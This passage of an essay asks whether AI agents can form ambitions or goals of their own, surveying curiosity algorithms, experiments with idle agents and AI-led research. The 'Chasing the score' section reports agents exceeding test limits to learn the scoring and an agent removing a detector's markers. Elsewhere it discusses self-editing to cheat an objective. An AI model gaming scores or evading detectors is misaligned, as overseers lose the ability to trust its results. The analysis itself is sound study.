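This rule also makes the arm abandon a task as soon as its error stops falling. Ambition often means continuing without visible improvement, as a mathematician does when she has been stuck on a proof for two years. Suppose the arm also had to guess which of ten numbered balls a machine would drop next. It would fail 90% of the time however long it practised. Before the arm learned to place blocks steadily, its record on the tower showed the same lack of improvement. An agent that follows recent progress alone can't tell a very hard task from an impossible one, so it is least likely to persist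 with the tasks that would make the best ambitions.

### Novelty search and ambitious objectives

Learning progress still depends on how well the agent does its tasks. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) proposed ignoring success. In evolutionary computation, a program keeps a population of candidate solutions and makes slightly altered copies of the highest-scoring ones. The score usually measures how close a candidate comes to an objective. The paper's method, novelty search, instead scores candidates by how much their behaviour differs from earlier behaviour.

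To measure this, the program keeps an archive of past behaviours. According to *NOVELEAT*, a paper on combining novelty search with ordinary objectives, the novelty of a candidate *x* is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours, μ<sub>1</sub> to μ<sub>*k*</sub>:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ<sub>1</sub>) + … + dist(*x*, μ<sub>*k*</sub>)]

Suppose the candidates are robots in a maze, the program records where each one stops, and *k* is 3. One robot stops in a familiar corner, 1, 1 and 2 metres from its nearest neighbours, so its score, the average distance, is about 1.3. Another stops in an unexplored passage, 5, 6 and 7 metres from its nearest neighbours, and scores 6. The program makes more copies of the second robot, even if that robot is further from the exit.

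Novelty search helps when a maze is deceptive. Suppose the exit is just behind a wall, and the only route to it first leads away from it. A program that rewards closeness to the exit will favour robots that stop at the wall and discard any that set off along the route. Under novelty search, the archive soon contains many robots at the wall, so stopping there scores almost nothing and robots that go elsewhere multiply. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, report that novelty search did significantly better than a search guided by the objective at navigating mazes and at making a two-legged robot walk. They conclude that the best way to solve some problems is to ignore the objective.

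They think this applies especially to ambitious problems. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they write that "the more ambitious the objective is, the less informative the gradient" of its score will be. The gradient is how much the score changes when a candidate changes slightly. Small improvements toward an easy objective raise the score and so guide the search, but the early steps needed to reach an ambitious one may not raise it at all. For example, Luigi Galvani's work with twitching frogs' legs led Alessandro Volta to the battery, which eventually led to the telegraph. Someone in the eighteenth century who judged discoveries by how well they sent messages across an ocean would have given Galvani's work no credit.

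"Ambitious" here describes an objective that is far from where the search begins and hard to approach by steps that each look like an improvement. It doesn't describe the searcher's motives or persistence. A novelty search could therefore meet an ambitious objective without having an ambition, because the program never tries to reach the exit. The person who runs the program is trying to get a robot out, and she chooses the maze, decides which differences in behaviour count, and stops the search when a robot succeeds.

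Lehman and Stanley also suggest that searching for fixed objectives may limit what machine learning as a whole can achieve. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to Erdős's problems count against a strong version of this claim, since Astra had a fixed objective in each case. Lehman and Stanley could answer that Astra learned from a huge body of mathematics, much of which people had worked out for other reasons, so others had already done the exploring. This is plausible, but it suggests that fixed objectives work well when enough earlier discoveries are available, not that they are a mistake.

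Their argument also doesn't count against having ambitions. A biologist who wants to cure a disease might spend ten years following up odd results in yeast because she thinks direct attempts at a cure are hopeless. She ignores the cure when she chooses each experiment, but it is still why she does them, and she would drop the yeast if she saw a way to cure the disease. Novelty search has no such purpose. It also scores each behaviour lower as similar ones fill the archive, so it is even less attached to what it finds than the arm is to its tasks.

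### Deriving an objective from the agent

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, tries to derive an agent's objectives from the agent itself. A subjective function is a higher-level objective that an agent uses to choose its goals, and it depends on features of the agent, such as what it expects. Gershman contrasts this with an ordinary objective, which designers can apply to any agent in the same way.

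His main example is expected prediction error. When the agent has chosen a goal, it receives a reward of 1 for being in the goal state and 0 otherwise. *V* is the total future reward that its way of acting would really bring on average, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. *V̂* is the agent's own estimate of *V*. At each step *t*, the prediction error is

δ<sub>*t*</sub> = reward at *t* + γ*V̂*(next state) − *V̂*(present state)

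This is positive when things go better than the agent expected. The subjective function, *U*, is the expected sum of these errors:

*U* = E[δ<sub>0</sub> + γδ<sub>1</sub> + γ²δ<sub>2</sub> + …] = *V* − *V̂*

The sum is this simple because the estimate for each next state is added and then subtracted one step later, leaving the rewards minus the agent's first estimate. This works only if the agent's estimates stay fixed, or change slowly, while it adds up the errors.

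Suppose a robot is choosing among four goals:

| Goal | Real value, *V* | Estimate, *V̂* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to a familiar room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Climb onto a ledge | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Jump a gap | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Enter a sealed room | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot would keep returning to the familiar room if it maximised value, but it tries the ledge if it maximises *U*. Once it has learned what climbing is worth, its estimate rises to 0.6 and *U* falls to 0, so it turns to something else.

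The robot has no obvious way to know that it should try the ledge, because it can't see the real value of 0.6. If it could, it would correct its estimate and expect no surprise. So it needs some separate way of telling where its estimates are too low, perhaps from experience of similar goals. Gershman recognises that the part of the agent that picks goals has to anticipate which ones will turn out better than expected.

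He also wants the function to be hard to cheat. Unlike the hedonistic agent in Everitt's model, Gershman's agent would gain nothing by making every state rewarding, because it would come to expect the reward and *U* would be 0. But an agent that could edit its own memory might cheat in another way, like someone erasing her memory of a detective novel to enjoy the ending again. If the agent reset its estimate for the ledge from 0.6 to 0, the climb would be worth 0.6 to it again.

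Gershman's case consists of this mathematics and some parallels with psychology, and he says the idea is not yet "fully worked out as a practical algorithm". One parallel is that people quickly get used to good fortune, which fits Millerd's experience of chasing credentials.

Designers would still have to make many choices, including the formula for *U*, the discount factor, how the agent learns its estimates and which states it can take as goals. Gershman asks whether any principle for choosing objectives is just a higher objective. He answers that his principle isn't a universal objective because it depends on the agent, so two agents with different expectations will choose different goals. That explains how agents with the same design could develop different interests, but not why those interests would be their own. A canteen that serves each diner the dish they have gone longest without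 will also give people different meals without letting them choose.

### New goals that grow out of given ones

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argue in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) that an agent may also acquire goals while pursuing the ones it already has. They think every autonomous system needs a goal from its designer to set it in motion, "whether this is a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature". They call a system an agent, in a stricter sense, if it can develop further goals. Its options depend on what it has learned, what it can do and what its surroundings allow. Its own actions change all of these, so two agents of the same type can end up with different goals.

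A capuchin monkey learns from other monkeys that it can get food by cracking things open with a stone. It may then start trying to crack open every object it finds, including kinds it has never seen another monkey open. Some octopuses have learned that they catch more prey when they hunt with certain fish, and might start looking for those fish when they set out to hunt.

These examples don't separate new ends from new means. The octopus looks for fish in order to eat, so finding them is an instrumental goal. The monkey is harder to judge. If it cracks unfamiliar objects because they might contain food, it has only extended a method. An experimenter could test this by feeding the monkey until it is full and then giving it shells it knows are empty. If it still cracks them, cracking has become an end in itself.

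Something like this can happen in machines. If the agent whose reward was always at the right-hand end of its maze learned simply to go right, going right began as a means and persisted after it stopped leading to the reward. But the agent would have acquired this goal through a gap in its training, and if it kept learning, it would probably lose the goal after failing to find the reward. The girl who took up chess to beat her brother also came to value what had begun as a means, but she noticed this and changed her plans because of it.

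*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* describes a limit on how far an agent's goals can grow from within. It calls a desire productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in a wide range of situations, typically by combining with beliefs to produce more specific desires. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because, when the rabbit sees some salad, it comes to want to eat it. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess, wants only to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. If it wanted to win chess matches, it would try to persuade people to play it. Its one desire can produce a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but none that concerns the world outside the board.

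According to this argument, an agent can test a belief against the world, for instance by looking out of the window to see whether it is raining, but it can't confirm a desire this way. New desires have to come from existing ones or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. An unproductive desire can produce only even narrower ones. A specialised machine will therefore never turn into a general agent on its own, however intelligent it becomes.

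The paper's claim is nearly true by definition. Someone who wants to visit Venice may come to want money, and a desire for money can direct behaviour in many more situations than a desire to see one city. This seems to be a counterexample, but under the paper's definition the desire to visit Venice was already productive, because it could produce the desire for money. The claim does not settle whether a particular machine's desire is narrow, and the paper grants that a desire to maximise paperclips would be highly productive.

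The exception for outside influences is also large. The capuchin learned about stones from other monkeys. Callard's aspirants depend on teachers and friends, and a teachable agent can take up a goal its designers never considered when somebody shows it how to pursue that goal. If learning from others counts as an outside influence, the argument applies only to a machine that develops in isolation, and few people become ambitious that way.

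### A fixed objective at one remove

All these methods face the same objection. The arm switched from the red block to the tower because the tower offered more progress, so progress seems to have been its goal all along, with the two tasks as means to it. Its designers had given it a fixed objective without naming a task. Gershman's mathematics supports this reading. His kind of agent chooses goals at one level and pursues them at another, but he concedes that it can be redescribed as an ordinary agent with one unchanging reward function if the agent's own condition, including its expectations, counts as part of the state of the world. He recommends using two levels because an agent that has settled on a goal has fewer things to consider, not because the two descriptions predict different behaviour.

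But an observer can always find some function that fits what a system does, as with the welding robot. If the existence of such a function were enough to rule out new ends, nothing could ever acquire one. The objection works only if the agent adopts its new goals for the sake of whatever the rule measures.

Some agents that use learning progress to choose their tasks have progress as their final goal, and others don't. Suppose one robot arm plans ahead to make as much learning progress as it can over its lifetime. When its error at stacking levels off at 0.20, it has a reason to ruin its technique, because if its error goes back up to 0.60, it can improve by 0.40 all over again. A second arm compares its recent progress only when picking a target, and then does whatever will achieve that target. It would never ruin its technique to make more progress, because it doesn't try to bring about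 progress. The rule it uses to pick targets explains where its goals come from, just as natural selection explains where people's curiosity comes from without making them want to spread their genes.

So a fixed rule for generating goals is not always a fixed objective. But the second arm's targets still don't look much like ends in the sense that matters for ambition. The arm stops pursuing the red block whenever the rule selects something else, and learning to build towers doesn't affect which targets it will accept next. A new end ought to keep some influence on the agent's behavior after the process that produced it has selected another target. If the arm kept building towers when it had nothing left to learn from them, or refused a target that would mean knocking one down, we would have better reason to say that it had acquired an end.

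Designers could build this in, for example by letting the targets an arm has already mastered affect how it ranks new ones. They would still have written that rule, and if they let the arm rewrite it, the arm would need a standard for doing so. But the regress about choosing ends shows that everyone has some standard they did not choose, so an unchosen rule can't settle the matter by itself.

### Human curiosity

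People did not choose the rules of their own curiosity either. Sigaud and colleagues describe the view that evolution produced two kinds of motivation. Hunger and similar drives respond to the state of the body and help an animal get what it needs now. Curiosity responds to how much the brain is learning and leads the animal to acquire knowledge and skills that may be useful later. They also quote Weng and colleagues, whose early definition of mental development describes it as the work of a program "coded in the genes or artificially designed".

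The human rule may resemble the arm's. Gershman cites Ten and colleagues (2021), who found that people track their learning progress when they explore out of curiosity, and Poli and colleagues (2025), who found that learning progress and novelty guide four-year-olds' exploration. A child who masters a jigsaw puzzle and asks for a harder one is doing much the same as the arm. If the arm's tasks are only means to progress, her puzzles seem to be too.

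Unlike the arm, children also invent extra requirements for themselves and then meet them. In experiments by Chu and Schulz, which Gershman describes, four- and five-year-olds had to get a pencil from a wall. Some pencils were within easy reach, and the children had to jump for others. When an adult told them to fetch a pencil, most took an easy one, but when the adult suggested making a game of it, they tended to jump. In another room, a spiral of tape and coloured dots led to a box of stickers, and most children who had been told to play walked all the way round the spiral.

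This shows that people can make up goals freely, but it doesn't show that the goals are new ends, because the children may have done it all for fun. Gershman would explain their behaviour by a subjective function too, though he leaves open whether expected prediction error is an adequate theory of how people choose goals. So human curiosity, by itself, seems to fail the same test as the machines.

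People hold machines to a stricter standard than artists when asking where their choices come from. McGregor, Mora McGinity and Griffiths, in *How Many Robots Does It Take?*, observe that people ask why a computer chose one note or colour over another, and are troubled when it has no good answer. An artist's answer would probably be no better, but people attribute her choice to inspiration. The researchers think goals often emerge and shift during creative work. If so, a goal can be an artist's own even if she can't say where it came from, and the same should hold for a robot.

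However, people are not driven by curiosity alone. Gershman mentions Terry Burrows, who in 2009 cleaned three standard office windows in 9.14 seconds and became the fastest window cleaner on record. He may have started out of curiosity, but near the record each improvement must have been tiny. An agent that followed learning progress would have switched to an easier skill long before. Psychologists have found that people often stick with a goal after it has stopped looking promising. Gershman counts this persistence as a possible drawback of choosing goals and pursuing them at separate levels, but adds that it may help when rewards are rare.

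Joan's thirty years of studying medieval Welsh must also have included long stretches in which she learned very little. By then she had colleagues, unfinished work and a love of the subject, any of which could have kept her working when her curiosity did not. A machine might have several motives too, but none of the systems described here does. Each chooses its goals by a single measure, such as progress, novelty or surprise, so when that measure falls to zero, the system has no other reason to continue.

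## What AI agents of 2025 and 2026 do with and without an assigned task

The robot arm chooses its targets by a rule that its designers wrote, but agents built on language models usually have no such rule. Developers train a model on human writing and on following instructions, and a surrounding program then lets it use tools, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. Since 2025, researchers have run such agents without a task, which can show whether they take up anything large or difficult and stay with it.

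### Ten cycles without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each, for ten cycles per run. He told each agent in its instructions that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. After each cycle, the program restarted the agent with its earlier messages and a note the agent had written to itself. The agent could also store memories and write to a human operator, who answered but usually did not start conversations.

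In seven of the 18 runs, the agents set themselves a project and worked through it. In four they ran experiments on their own behaviour, and in the other seven they wrote philosophy about their own nature. All six runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. xAI's Grok 4 did each of the three activities once.

One o3 agent proposed a search algorithm inspired by the scent trails ants use to find routes, but with some trails that repel instead of attracting. It wrote out equations for a small example and drafted a simulation. It could not run the code, so it checked the code by reasoning through it and found four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability. Instead, it began by reading its notes about itself, and then revised the experiment.

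The ant project looks like the closest thing to an ambition in these runs. Its goal was somewhat difficult, and the agent kept working on it until the last cycle although it was free to drop it. But the program restarted the agent after every response, so the agent did not have to do anything to keep going. Nobody tested the algorithm, and the run ended before the agent had succeeded at anything, so the run does not show what it would have aimed for next.

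It is also doubtful that the goal was the agent's own. The instructions described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", and it set itself the aim of building a rich knowledge base "through continuous exploration". Before the Gemini agent settled on a topic, the operator told it that its function was unguided exploration. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation of the behaviour, and he does not claim that the agents are self-aware. No agent asked for more abilities or tried to outlast its session, which Omohundro's chess robot would have had reason to do.

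Szeider calls some of the models deterministic because they followed the same pattern in all three runs, but three runs are too few to show this. A model that chose projects only 70% of the time would still have about a 34% chance (0.7³) of choosing them in all three. All the agents also had the same instructions, so the experiment can't separate a model's tendencies from its response to those particular words.

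### Calculators and palindromes

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) required an agent to propose a task before solving it. The agent used Qwen3-4B, a small model, and could keep notes in a file from one run to the next. The researchers describe what it did but do not count the runs.

Left to itself, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter, checkers for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes, and several programs that check for square or perfect numbers. These exercises are common in such models' training data. Sometimes the agent forgot to record that it had finished a task and proposed the same one again. It looked through the files around it only if its instructions encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck reading the same ones. When a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent complied in the next run,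 but it then lost the advice because it had not saved it.

This agent reached its goals, but none was hard for it or led to a higher one. Going from a prime-number checker to a square-number checker is much like finishing one weld and starting another. Imitation explains its choice of tasks well, since programming courses are full of them, and its instructions explain most of the rest. Nachkov and colleagues expect that developers could train agents to choose tasks that build toward something larger. Such an agent might take on a higher aim after each success, but its trainers would have selected it for doing so, and people could still dispute whose aims they were.

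### Unfinished work in four offices

Perhaps the agents did so little because they had nothing worth doing. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) tested this by giving agents the files of four fictional public services: a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and a programme for monitoring waterways. The files contained work that needed doing, such as reviews awaiting a decision and conflicting records. Only the agent could change the files, so no message or deadline could prompt it to act.

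The experiment tested ten models with four prompts. Three were open-ended: "Do what you want", "Explore the environment and decide what to do" and "You have no assigned task". The fourth asked for a short summary of the files. Each combination of model, prompt and service had 15 runs of up to 50 turns, for a total of 2,400 runs.

| | Open-ended prompts | Assigned summary |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent read the service's records | 96.9% | 50.0% |
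| Runs in which it produced a file or a task of its own | 18.7% | 86.0% |

In about 80% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote no files and continued until it ran out of turns or time. In a typical run, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 spent 36 of its 50 turns listing folders. In 37% of the runs that produced files, the agent wrote only boilerplate, such as a file containing "hello world".

Kozachek and Srivastava later added a prompt that pointed to the files without naming a task: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Nine of the ten models were unchanged from the earlier runs. They named a piece of unfinished work in 59% of the new runs and worked on one in 3.1%. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had replaced an older Claude model, worked on a piece of unfinished work in 87% of its runs, but in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records.

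These results fit Boudry's claim that models want nothing, but training a model to follow instructions could also make it hesitate to act without them, whatever goals it had. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, and the program gave it no way to ask for one. A temporary clerk whose manager said "Do what you want" on her first day in a hospital might also read the files and change nothing. Most of the ten models are small or date from 2025, so the trial provides little evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

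Working for more turns doesn't make an agent more ambitious. Agents spent nearly a third of their exploration turns rereading files, which brought them no closer to a goal. Even when assigned a summary, one Llama run rewrote it for all 50 turns, while DeepSeek-V3, a larger Chinese model, finished in three.

### Model, prompt or chance

The choice of model made the largest difference. Under open-ended prompts, the share of runs that produced something ranged from 0% for Google's Gemma 3 to 90% for Apertus, a Swiss model whose files were mostly boilerplate. The four services differed by less than three percentage points.

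The wording of the prompt also affected the results. Kozachek and Srivastava gave two of the models four reworded prompts with the same meanings, and Llama's rate ranged from 30% to 100% across the wordings and services. Among the college files, 60% of a Qwen model's runs under "Do what you want." included a statement that it needed an instruction. For the prompts "Do whatever you would like to do." and "It is entirely up to you what you do.", that rate was 0% for one and 100% for the other.

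Chance also affected the results. When the researchers repeated one prompt with the budget files, Llama's rate rose from 53% to 100% and Apertus's from 73% to 100%, with 15 runs each time. Nine of the ten models still had the same most frequent outcome, though the newer Claude model again replaced the older one. The rewordings also didn't change the kind of output. Llama still wrote boilerplate, and any files Qwen wrote agreed with the records.

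A model has habits that survive a change of wording, but whether it acts in a given case may depend on a phrase or on luck. The daughter who means to win back the family farm would not give up because somebody said "It is entirely up to you" instead of "Do what you want". If a goal disappears when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning, it was hardly the agent's own.

### Consistent preferences

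A goal might also show in a consistent pattern of choices, even if the agent never starts a project. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked whether language models merely repeat opinions or have values that shape their decisions. They collected models' choices across many scenarios and checked whether a single utility function could account for them. No such function can account for circular preferences, such as preferring a cure to a forest, a forest to a library and a library to a cure.

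Mazeika and colleagues also examined choices under uncertainty. Suppose a model's choices imply a utility of 10 for curing a disease, 6 for planting a forest and 0 for neither. A 50% chance of the cure then has an expected utility of 5, so a consistent model should choose the guaranteed forest. At 70% the expected utility is 7, and the model should take the gamble. They report that models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable, and conclude that models develop value systems that developers did not program.

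This is some evidence against Heylighen's view that a language model takes all its goals from the user's prompt. It is also a stricter test than finding a function that fits the welding robot, because a single function has to fit many different choices. But imitation would produce much the same result. Most people who write about cures and forests have fairly consistent opinions about them, so a model that got better at writing like a typical person would become more consistent too.

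Szeider's experiment shows how far a model's statements about itself can depend on the text it is given. After the tenth cycle, he asked each model to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (on a par with a mature human's). Grok 4 answered 1 every time. When he gave Grok the conversation history of Claude Sonnet 4 and asked the same question, Grok's average rating rose to 9.3. He asked about experience, not goals, but a stated ambition could change just as easily.

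The models' ranking by how often they produced something was more consistent across settings than their ranking by how often they read the available records. Kozachek and Srivastava compared ten models in a nearly empty folder and with the public-service files. The rankings by output in the two settings had a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order. The rankings by reading had a correlation of only 0.19, although that comparison rests on just two files in the nearly empty folder.

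Even consistent preferences would not amount to ambition. A person can rank forty flavours of ice cream consistently without making any effort to get one. A model can likewise state a preference without giving anything up. It would be stronger evidence of ambition if a model kept giving up something else it demonstrably chose in order to pursue a difficult goal.

### Who sets the direction of AI research

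When AI systems work on AI research, the goals are hard and the work can be long. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks "at least" 16 hours long. The measurement came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and was near the upper limit of what its tests could measure.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

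Later that month, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leads" is a level on a six-level scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At that level, a person describes the task in general terms and oversees the work, and the AI is able to do most of it. At the highest level, the AI would also identify the problem and decide what work to do. Anthropic says Claude has not reached that level in any area it measured.

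"Leads" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, where a person who leads a research group normally has a large say in what the group studies. By Anthropic's definition, Claude leads a task if somebody else chose the task and Claude did most of the remaining work. Claude chooses its means and works with little supervision, but it need not choose any ends.

Both companies measured their own systems. OpenAI describes its efforts as preliminary. Anthropic drew on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, it acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. It is hard to guess whether the figures are more likely to be too high or too low, because the companies might want to impress investors with how much their systems do or to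 reassure the public that humans are in charge.

OpenAI sorted the text that its coding agents produced by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is limited evidence about direction, because decisions take few words. A researcher could spend a month writing code because of a single sentence in an email, and a word count for that month would also show almost no planning.

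Approval is another difficulty. Suppose an agent proposes ten experiments and a tired supervisor approves all ten after a glance. She has formally set the direction, but the agent came up with what to study. If she had asked for ways to make training cheaper, the agent would still be choosing means. It would come closer to choosing ends if it proposed dropping that aim for another and gave reasons she had not thought of.

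HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic still sees a large gap in what it calls research taste, the judgment to decide which problems are worth solving. Closing that gap would not by itself give a machine ambitions. A good consultant can tell a client which problems are worth solving without caring about any of them. But an agent that could not tell a promising problem from a dull one would struggle to find an ambition of its own.

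### Chasing the score

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that exceeded their limits in a test seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

The simplest explanation is that the agents pursued an assigned goal too far. A high score would count as success, and knowing how the scoring worked could help them get one. The agent that removed the detector's markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment did something similar. Pursuing an assigned result this hard shows persistence, and perhaps that the result is difficult to achieve, but it doesn't show that the agent chose it.

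However, training may have taught the agents to seek high scores whether or not this accomplishes the task, much as the agent in the maze may have learned only to go right. High scores would then be a goal that nobody meant to give them. One test that would help settle this is to give an honest solution fewer points than an empty file. An agent that sought the score rather than the completion of the task would submit the empty file.

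The girl who took up chess examined her goal, but even an agent of the second kind would not have done so. It would only have come to want points, which its developers did not intend.

### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

The existing trials don't establish whether an agent takes up a project because of the wording of its prompt, because people in its training text do such things, or because it has a goal that governs what it does. An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time.

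Researchers could start by inventing ten puzzle games that nobody has written about, so that human writing would give a model little reason to favour any of them. Each agent would play all ten and then have free time. Testing five models with six prompt wordings, and running each combination 40 times, would take 1,200 runs. The prompts should not mention exploring, improving or persisting, and the names and order of the games should change from run to run. An agent that chose at random would return to any one game in about four runs out of 40. If a model returned to the same game in 20 of its 40 runs with each wording, whatever the game was called, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

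The next step is to make the favourite game use up more of an agent's moves. Suppose each session allows 100 moves. The researchers first find out which game an agent chooses when its favourite is missing, and then count each move in the favourite as five. The agent can now make 20 moves in its favourite or 100 in the other game. If it keeps choosing the favourite over many sessions, including long stretches without improvement, it is giving up moves in a game it would otherwise have chosen. Researchers would also tell a comparison group to play the part of someone devoted to the game. They could then see whether the first group behaves differently from this one, and whether agents that write about their devotion also keep choosing the game when it gives them fewer moves.

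| Change | If the wording explains the choice | If imitation explains it | If the agent has a lasting goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the prompt | The choice changes | Little changes | Little changes |
| Rename the games | Little changes | The choice follows attractive names | The choice follows the game |
| Raise the price | The agent switches unless the prompt praises persistence | The agent may write of devotion and still switch | The agent keeps paying |

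Agents carry their projects from session to session in notes, so the researchers should also swap the notes of two agents that run on the same model but pursue different games. If each agent continues the other's project, its goal was in the notes and not in the model. This would not prove that the agents had no goals, because a person with amnesia might also be taken in by a stranger's diary, and the notes could be counted as part of the agent, just as memory is part of a person. But an agent that returned to its old game despite the notes would be hard to explain as a program that continues whatever text it finds.

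Two further changes would test the remaining marks. The researchers would let some agents master their game and send them no message afterwards, to see whether they look for a harder version or start the same one again. They would tell other agents that a fault in the game awards points at random. An agent that wanted points could carry on as before, while one that cared about playing well would have a reason to repair the game or leave it. To check that agents were responding to the fault and not just to new information, the researchers would tell a third group something equally new but irrelevant, such as the colour of the computer's building.

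Imitation would be the hardest explanation to rule out, because people also learn what to want from others, as Deutsch's admirer of Faraday did. If an agent took up a goal from human writing, gave up other things for it over hundreds of sessions and dropped it only for good reasons, imitation would explain where the goal came from. None of these measurements could show whether the agent would be disappointed to fail.
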